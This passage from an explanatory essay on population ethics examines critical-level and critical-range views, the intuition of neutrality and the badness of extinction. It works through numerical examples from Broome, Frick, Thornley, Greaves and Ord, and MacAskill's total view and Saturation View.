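At q = 0 this is always positive. At q = 4 it equals 2.4 × 10^11 − 2N, which is negative if more than 120 billion people would have lived in the future, about fifteen times the present population. Above that number, killing everyone alive no longer makes the world worse. Narrowing the range helps only a little. If the range stopped at 2.1, the threshold would be 2.4 trillion future lives, still well below Broome's conservative estimate.

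Broome's objection about global warming has the same structure. His *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate by Tamma Carleton and colleagues that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be killing around 7 million people a year in 2100. The change in population could still be large enough to neutralize the badness of those deaths. Nothing in human demography seems to return the population to its old path after a disturbance, so a few extra people now mean some extra people in every later generation. Extinction changes the size of the population even more. Many people drawn to the intuition of neutrality also think extinction would be very bad, and Broome concludes from this conflict that both intuitions should be examined.

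Neutrality can also cancel gains. Kieran Setiya, writing in *Boston Review*, used it to argue against longtermism, the view that moral decisions must take account of even very distant consequences. Setiya argued that if extra lives don't make the world better, small risks of extinction shouldn't dominate our ethics. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality has disturbing consequences of its own. If the neutral range starts at zero and has no upper limit, world peace is plausibly incommensurable with extinction, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and the people born later have excellent lives.

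If the critical range has no upper limit, a single extra person is enough to stop survival from being better than extinction, because some critical level is always high enough to outweigh the gains to everyone else. A range with an upper limit avoids this when future lives are above the limit. But such a range implies that adding enough excellent lives can outweigh losses to people now alive, which is close to the longtermist argument that Setiya wanted to block.

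### Broome's uncertainty and Frick's alternative

Broome gives up the neutral range but is still unsure whether extinction is bad. In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome wrote that we must expect the absence of so many people to be "either a good thing or a bad thing". Broome finds it more plausible that it is bad, but thinks philosophers have a lot of work to do before anyone can be sure. This uncertainty follows from Broome's theory. If there is one neutral level, c, and we don't know where it is, we may not know whether w − c is positive, and when N is large, a small difference in c can turn a huge loss into a huge gain.

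Broome suggests that part of the intuition of neutrality may survive as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by remaining childless even if a child would have made the world better, and perhaps humanity has no responsibility to add good lives either. If so, extinction would be just as bad, but the reason to prevent it would be weaker.

Johann Frick keeps the neutral range and looks for another reason to care about extinction. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) rejects the view that we should want humanity to last because we should maximize the number of happy lives. The alternative reason is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that we should respond to this value by trying to sustain humanity. Frick thinks the same holds for other things that can last if we look after them, such as languages and species. Cherishing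 a language involves wanting it to survive, whereas we may savour a concert without wanting it to go on for ever.

This fits the way many people think about extinction better than a sum over future lives does. It also explains why someone could be indifferent between a future of ten billion people and one of twenty billion, yet horrified at a future with none. Frick doesn't say how strong the reason is, though, which matters if we want to combine it with a critical-range view. In the example above with 10^16 future lives at level 2, survival scores about 2 × 10^16 lower than extinction at q = 4. A fixed bonus for humanity's survival would have to be worth over 80,000 times the loss to everyone alive to make extinction worse at every critical level in the range. Frick's reason is more useful to someone who doesn't add it to the sum at all.

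Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to Frick's assumption that possible people can't be harmed by never existing. Mogensen notes that valuing humanity for its own sake also raises the question of what has to survive. Someone moved by that value might not care about a future whose inhabitants are radically unlike us, however good their lives are.

### Survival or a better future?

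Even if extinction is bad, preventing it may not be the best use of resources. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* (2024), Thornley imagines a donor with £1 billion. Humanity has a 10 per cent chance of going extinct this century, in which case future welfare is roughly zero, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving, in which case 10^16 people will live at an average welfare level of 10. The donor can slightly reduce the risk of extinction by giving the money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent global catastrophes. Or they can give it to Emergent Ventures, which funds ideas to improve society, and raise average future welfare from 10 to 10.01 if humanity survives.

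The preprint gives the reduced extinction risk as 9.99 per cent, but its calculations use 9.9 per cent. At 9.99 per cent, even the total view would favour the better future. The expected values below use 9.9 per cent.

| | Reduce the risk | Raise the average |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 9.01 × 10^16 | 9.009 × 10^16 |
| c = 1 | 8.109 × 10^16 | 8.109 × 10^16 |
| c = 4 | 5.406 × 10^16 | 5.409 × 10^16 |

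The total view narrowly favours reducing the risk, and a critical-level view with c = 4 narrowly favours raising the average. On a range from 0 to 4, the options are incommensurable. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.001 × (10 − c) per potential future person, which shrinks as c rises. Raising the average adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 per potential future person whatever c is, because everyone who would exist is slightly better off. The two are equal when 10 − c = 9, so the preference switches at c = 1.

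Thornley concludes that becoming more confident in the total view should make us put relatively more weight on survival. The direction is right, but the switching point depends on the invented numbers. If the same money cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the switch would come at c = 9.1, and a view with c = 4 would clearly favour survival. A positive critical level lowers the amount worth spending to prevent extinction, but we need facts about costs to tell whether prevention is still worth its actual cost.

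### What counts as one life?

N(w − c) equals total future welfare minus c for every life. So on a critical-level view, the value of the future depends on both how much welfare it contains and how many lives that welfare is divided into. The table shows three ways of dividing 10^17 units of welfare, with c = 4.

| Number of lives | Average level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 5 | 2 × 10^16 |
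| 4 × 10^16 | 2.5 | −6 × 10^16 |

A defender may welcome this, since part of the appeal of a positive critical level was that it favours long lives over several short ones. But a positive critical level also makes the value of the future depend on where one life ends and another begins, which Thornley argues is a reason to reject critical-level and critical-range views.

In Thornley's main example, Emile lives through a period worth 5 and then enters a machine that replaces some of his cells with those of a different person, Leah. At setting 0 the machine replaces none of them, and at setting 1,000 it replaces his whole brain and body. Whoever walks out then lives through a period worth 4. Suppose the critical level is also 4. If both periods belong to one life, that life contributes 9 − 4 = 5. If they belong to two lives, the contributions are 5 − 4 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0, for a total of 1.

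If there is a sharp boundary between the same life and a new one, then at some point replacing a few more cells cuts the value from 5 to 1. An ordinary life at level 8 contributes 4 and one at level 6 contributes 2, so this tiny change takes the outcome from better than the life at 8 to worse than the life at 6. With a critical range from 0 to 4, the outcome goes from better than both to incommensurable with both.

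Defenders could accept the drop, since the identity of lives matters a great deal on their view. Thornley replies that it becomes harder to believe identity matters so much once we see how little it can take to turn one life into two.

Another reply is that the welfare of a whole life needn't be the sum of the welfare of its parts. To remove the drop completely, Emile's combined life would have to be at level 5, exactly 4 less than the sum of its two periods. The same would have to be true of any two periods, however short. Each new moment of a life would then add its own welfare minus 4, so it would be better to die than to live through a moment worth less than 4 on its own. Moving c closer to zero makes the drop smaller, but it also brings the view closer to the total view.

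A more promising reply is to apply the discount by degrees. The amount subtracted from Emile's second period could rise by 0.004 with each setting, reaching 4 at setting 1,000. But suppose a scientist can create either a copy of Tutankhamun, who would live at level 9, or an entirely new person at level 10. With c = 4, the new person contributes 6, so creating the copy is better if its discount is below 3. That may depend on how closely the copy's memories and tastes match the pharaoh's. Critical-level theorists had criticized the average view for making our choices depend on facts about ancient Egyptians, and their own view would now do something similar.

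They can avoid this by holding that a life can't resume once it has ended. Tutankhamun's copy is then a new life, however closely it resembles his. But on this view, a wonderful life that stopped existing for an instant every few minutes would count as a long series of short lives. Because c is subtracted for each short life, enough of these interrupted wonderful lives would be worse than any given population of awful ones.

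Thornley's cases count against these views, but the total view isn't entirely free of the problem. It is unaffected by the boundaries between lives only if welfare adds up across the parts of a life, which many philosophers deny. If Emile's two periods made a single life worth 12, say because the second completed a project begun in the first, then counting them as two lives would lower the value on the total view from 12 to 9. On a critical-level view with c = 4, the drop would be larger, from 8 to 1.

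### Animals and copied minds

Humans may be a small minority of the individuals whose welfare counts. Mogensen points out that many wild animals have huge numbers of offspring, almost all of which die before they can reproduce. Some authors conclude that most wild animals have lives that aren't worth living. Mogensen thinks the arguments are far from conclusive, but on a critical-level view a life doesn't have to be bad to make the outcome worse. If c is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in a satisfying way, most animal lives probably fall below it, even if they are above zero.

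Extinction then also matters through its effect on wild animals. An engineered pandemic that killed all humans would probably spare distantly related species, and wild animals could spread into the land we left. With c = 4, each extra animal at level 1 lowers the value of the world by 3. The human tendency to destroy wildlife would therefore count in favour of our survival, and the possibility that people might one day save Earth's animals from a dying planet by taking them elsewhere would count against it. Mogensen finds these implications astonishing, and they are hard to accept for anyone who thinks a decent animal life is good.

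Blackorby and colleagues proposed giving different species different critical levels. They thought a positive level was reasonable for humans partly because our lives are unified over time. Species with less integrated lives would get a lower level, and species whose members live only in the present would get zero. Mogensen objects that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level for humans is 4, ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total value of 960 billion. If the critical level for ants is zero and each ant lives at level 0.001, a little over 960 trillion ants would be better. It is therefore hard to both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and reward unified lives by adjusting only the critical level.

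Mogensen's other example comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who describes a future economy run mostly by emulated minds, made by scanning human brains. Hanson expects these minds to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to carry out one task. A spur's life may be pleasant, but it is too short to contain much welfare. Mogensen concludes that if each spur counts as a separate person, a positive critical level implies that Hanson's future would be a moral catastrophe.

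Suppose an emulated mind at welfare level 100 makes a thousand spurs, each worth 0.01. Total welfare is 110. With a critical level of c = 4, counting the spurs as separate lives gives 96 − 3,990 = −3,894, while treating them as branches of the original life and subtracting c once gives 106. A future full of such minds could therefore be terrible or very good, depending on whether we count spurs as separate lives.

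Thornley shows that cases in which people split in two raise a problem whether or not the resulting branches are discounted. If each split brings a discount of 4 and each resulting branch is worth 1, splitting makes the world worse even when every branch is happy and continuous with the original person. Enough splitting is then worse than any population of awful lives. Thornley expects defenders to conclude that branches shouldn't be discounted. But then enough branches with lives barely worth living would be better than any population of wonderful lives, which is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

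## Why does MacAskill object to critical-level views and still end up with a critical level?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), so he needs a view about whether extra lives make the world better. In Chapter 8 he defends the total view and objects to critical-level views, but he ends with a "low but positive critical level" for anyone unsure which theory is right.

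### The objection in chapter 8

MacAskill describes a view with a single threshold, on which adding lives with "low but positive wellbeing" is bad. He grants that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but objects that it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding "lives full of suffering" can be better than adding good ones.

Mises Wire's *Ethics for Inhumans*, a hostile review of the book, replies that we should refuse to rank populations that fall below the critical level. That avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but with c = 4, we could no longer say that adding ten people at level 3 is better than adding ten people at −10. A critical range deals with the problem better, because it still ranks populations of the same size.

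MacAskill discusses the intuition of neutrality, the idea behind critical ranges, separately because the Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow from a range that reaches down to zero. He writes that all proposed defences of the intuition "suffer from devastating objections". One of his considerations is that if we imagine happy children's lives continuing to go well, the world seems at least a little better for their existence. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* points out that these children already exist. Someone can think it good that they go on living without thinking it was good to create them.

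MacAskill inclines towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. He and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement saying that a theory that implies it should not be rejected for that reason alone. The argument for accepting it resembles the one from Pareto plus, but its first premise is harder to deny. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a later draft by MacAskill, calls this premise Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off and we also add people with good lives, the result is at least as good. Critical-level views are incompatible even with this premise. Suppose we raise ten people from level 100 to 101 and add 990 people at level 1. With c = 4, the gain to the ten adds 10 to the total value and the new people subtract 2,970, so the change counts as a large loss, although nobody is worse off.

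The other premise is that a more equal population with higher average welfare is better than a less equal one of the same size. The blog Astral Codex Ten defends it by considering the change in reverse. Few of us would want to take ten billion people at level 95 and move half of them to 80 and the other half to 100. The blog's author is still more confident that the Repugnant Conclusion is false than that every step towards it is sound, and so rejects it. Critical-level theorists can reason the same way, but they have to give up Dominance Addition, which is a larger concession than giving up Pareto plus.

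### How uncertainty produces a critical level

MacAskill doesn't think the case for the total view is conclusive. His approach to moral uncertainty is to weight each theory's values by our credence in it, meaning our degree of confidence, and then choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose someone has 80 per cent credence in the total view and 20 per cent in a critical-level view with c = 4. If both theories use the same units, the expected value of adding a life at welfare level w is

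0.8w + 0.2(w − 4) = w − 0.8

This person should act as if the critical level were 0.8, which is their effective critical level. A life at level 0.5 is worth 0.5 on the total view and −3.5 on the other view, so its expected value is −0.3. They should therefore treat adding this life as a loss, even though they believe it probably makes the world better.

The general result, from Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), is that credence in several critical-level theories works like credence in a single one whose level is the weighted average of theirs. MacAskill says the approach extends to theories that try to capture the intuition of neutrality. One such theory is presentism, on which people who don't yet exist at the time of a decision have no moral value. It assigns zero to an added life whatever its welfare, so it doesn't move the threshold. With 40 per cent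 credence in the total view, 10 per cent in c = 4 and 50 per cent in presentism, the expected value is 0.5w − 0.4, which is still zero at w = 0.8.

The effective critical level is positive because any credence in a positive critical level raises the average. Whether it is low depends on the credences. For someone split equally between the total view and a critical-level view with c = 12, it is 6.

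MacAskill's procedure also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion in practice. At an effective level of 0.8, adding one life at −10 has an expected value of −10.8, while adding 37 lives at 0.5 has an expected value of −11.1. The procedure therefore favours adding the awful life, which is the kind of choice he objects to in critical-level views. He can reply that the procedure is only a guide to acting when we are unsure, and doesn't imply that the awful life is really the better addition.

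The *Critique* objects that the calculation leaves out asymmetric views, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one isn't good. These views also assign zero to an added happy life, so they don't raise the threshold for a single life, but they can change the value of a whole population. Suppose nine people are at level 10 and one is at −50. The group's value is 40 on the total view and −50 on a simple asymmetric view, so with equal credence in each, its expected value is −5. For a future that will contain some terrible lives, this effect matters more than a small shift in c.

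### Why large numbers favour these views

Greaves and Ord also show that when populations are large, total and critical-level views tend to largely determine expected value, even if we think they are probably false. Suppose we can add a person at level 20 to a population whose average is 50. The total view counts this as a gain of 20 whatever the population size. On the average view, the loss is 30 divided by the new population size, so it is 3 if there were nine people before and 0.03 if there were 999. If our credence is 1 per cent in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view, and we treat one unit of average welfare as equal to one unit of total welfare, adding the person has an expected value of about −2.8 in the small population and 0.17 in the large one.

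On the total view, the stakes of extinction grow with the number of future people, while they stay fixed on a view that counts only present people. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that the present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million whole lives, and the expected gain is 700 million future lives. The case for the sacrifice on the total view is therefore 99 times as strong as the case against it on the view that counts only present people. A credence in the total view of about 1 per cent of one's credence in the other view is enough to justify the sacrifice.

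A positive critical level lowers these figures without changing the pattern. If lives average level 10, an effective critical level of 0.8 reduces the 99 to 91, and a level of 4 reduces it to 59. But large numbers can also count against adding people. In Greaves and Ord's example of space colonisation, settlers have lives half as good as those on Earth. If that puts them at level 5 and the effective critical level is 6, every settler counts as a loss, and with enough settlers the total loss outweighs everything else.

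The same reasoning implies that enough lives barely above the effective critical level are preferable to any population of wonderful lives, and a tiny credence in critical-level views is enough to get this result. Greaves and Ord compare it to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for your wallet and maximizing expected value seems to require handing it over. They accept that such cases may be a reason to modify expected-value reasoning, but think that realistic decisions about extinction are more like buying fire insurance. That reply seems fair for someone with a credence of several per cent in these theories, but it doesn't help someone whose credence is one in a billion.

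### Units and incommensurability

The effective level of 0.8 depends on both theories using the same units. Multiplying all values in the view with c = 4 by ten raises the effective critical level to about 2.9, and dividing them by ten lowers it to about 0.1. Equal units are a natural choice here, because the two theories value gains to existing people in the same way. The total view and the average view have less in common, and Greaves and Ord note that rescaling one of them can reverse a decision. They list Broome among the philosophers who deny that values can be compared across theories at all.

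The effect of large numbers doesn't depend on the exchange rate between theories, as long as there is one and it stays the same as the population grows. But the rate determines how large the numbers must be. Greaves and Ord's figure of 99 assumes that a given gain to existing people counts equally in each theory. When Greaves and Ord scale the theories to have equal influence, they find that the outcome depends on the details. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warned against moving straight from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, partly because several ways of comparing theories are reasonable.

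Critical-range views raise a different problem, because expected value needs one number from each theory and a critical range doesn't supply one. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that leave some outcomes unranked, so their result doesn't cover critical ranges. Using the midpoint of a range from 0 to 4 would turn the theory into a critical-level view with c = 2 and discard the incommensurability.

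A better option is to repeat the calculation for every level in the range. With 80 per cent credence in the total view and 20 per cent in a range from 0 to 4, this gives an effective critical range from 0 to 0.8. A range from 0 to 12 shrinks to one from 0 to 2.4. For someone certain of that wider range, extinction is incommensurable with a large future of lives at level 10, but for someone with only 20 per cent credence in it, survival is better at every level in the effective range. Adding uncertainty makes the verdict more definite, which may make us suspicious of the method. This happens because the calculation treats the total view's precise numbers as fully comparable with values that the range leaves open.

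### Are lives above zero?

In chapter 9, MacAskill uses surveys to assess whether the future is likely to be good, and Astral Codex Ten summarises the results. In one study, people rated their lives. In another, different people marked the neutral point on the scale, where life stops being worth living. Together, the results suggest that 5 to 10 per cent of people are below that point. In a further study, researchers asked people at random moments whether they would like to skip what they were doing, and inferred that about 12 per cent would skip their whole lives. When researchers asked Americans directly, 40 per cent said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 44 per cent equal amounts, and 16 per cent more suffering. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. Results in India were similar.

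Where people put the neutral point depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects estimates that range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a ten-point scale and average 2.82. In one British pilot survey, people put it at 1.26 when asked when life is no longer worth living, but at 5.30 when asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. Thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are worth 60 units of wellbeing if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

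These studies are designed to find the zero level, and they don't determine c. If 90 per cent of people are above zero, we still don't know how many are above 4. Two people can also agree completely about how good a life is for the person living it but disagree about whether adding it improves the world.

One survey in Dupret and Plant's collection comes closer to asking about c. Its 1,800 respondents in Brazil, China and Britain compared policies that save people from dying, then policies that save people from non-existence. The implied neutral points were 2.39 and 2.54 respectively. This is weak evidence that people don't place the two thresholds far apart, and it is weaker still because the survey mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

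### Does a low critical level matter?

Plant (2023), in a review of *What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill defends the total view in only about four pages. Plant accepts that even a whole book would not have convinced the critics, but objects that MacAskill tells general readers his premises aren't particularly controversial, even though many philosophers reject the total view outright. The criticism is fair, and MacAskill's step from uncertainty to a critical level only partly answers it. That step gives rival theories some weight, but how much weight they get depends on how convincing his four-page defence is.

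Plant treats MacAskill as a supporter of the total view, because a low critical level is "practically identical" to it. This is right for extinction if future lives are good. If they average level 10, for example, an effective critical level of 0.8 reduces the value of the future by only 8 per cent.

A low critical level can matter much more when we choose what kind of future to build. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that the best future may have a vast population at lower welfare on the total view, but a small one at high welfare on critical-level views. Suppose the same resources could support 600 people at level 2 or 100 people at level 10. On the total view, the larger population is better, by 1,200 to 1,000. At an effective level of 0.8, the smaller one is better, by 920 to 720. The difference is greater for very short lives. Hanson's mind at level 100 with a thousand spurs at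 0.01 each is worth 110 on the total view. With a critical level of 0.8, it is worth about −691 if each spur counts as a separate life.

### The Saturation View

By April 2026, MacAskill was looking for an alternative to both theories. In the Forethought draft, which came out of work with Christian Tarsney, he still says there are fairly strong arguments for the total view, but he lists four implications he finds very unintuitive. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any amount of extreme suffering. A gamble with a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome, and vast suffering otherwise, can be better than guaranteed bliss. An infinite population at welfare level 1 has the same infinite total as one at level 2. And with fixed resources, the best future may consist almost entirely of copies of one life.

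A positive critical level helps only with the suffering case, and only partly, since enough lives just above c can still outweigh any amount of suffering. It doesn't help with the case of the copies. Suppose three very different people live at levels 98, 99 and 100. Raising them all to 100 is an improvement. If only welfare levels matter, the result is exactly as good as three identical copies of the best-off person, so the copies are better than the original three. With c = 4, the copies score 288 and the original three score 285. A critical range gives the same ranking, since the populations are the same size.

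MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, and the Saturation View is meant to explain why. It arranges possible experiences in a space where similar ones are close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place and nearby, but it adds less where there is already more welfare, and no region's value can exceed a maximum. To block the Repugnant Conclusion, the view also assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the space. MacAskill defends this assumption partly because it gives plausible results, so anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion has little reason to grant it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly that the view still assumes a theorist can derive the best future.

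The view violates separability. In a simplified version, a region with total welfare x has value x/(x + 1). Suppose we can add 1 unit of welfare in one region or 0.5 in another. If both are empty, the first option adds 0.5 and the second about 0.33. If the first region already contains 9 units and the second is still empty, the first option adds only about 0.009, so the second is better. The ranking therefore depends on the welfare of people who might be long dead or in another galaxy.

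MacAskill argues that this effect is milder than on the average view, because existing lives affect the ranking only if their experiences are similar to those we might add. Most facts about ancient Egyptians would therefore be irrelevant. Value can also rise almost in proportion to welfare until a region contains an enormous number of near-copies, which keeps the Saturation View close to the total view in ordinary cases. But the two differ most over very large futures, because only the Saturation View puts an upper limit on value. Someone who follows the method of chapter 8, giving weight to both views and maximising expected value, will therefore tend to follow the total view when enough lives are at stake.

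The loss of separability also affects how MacAskill's view treats suffering. If suffering has diminishing weight too, then in a world that already contains enough of it, adding a vast amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can be better than adding nothing. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. This implication is at least as hard to accept as the Sadistic Conclusion, which is his objection to critical-level views.
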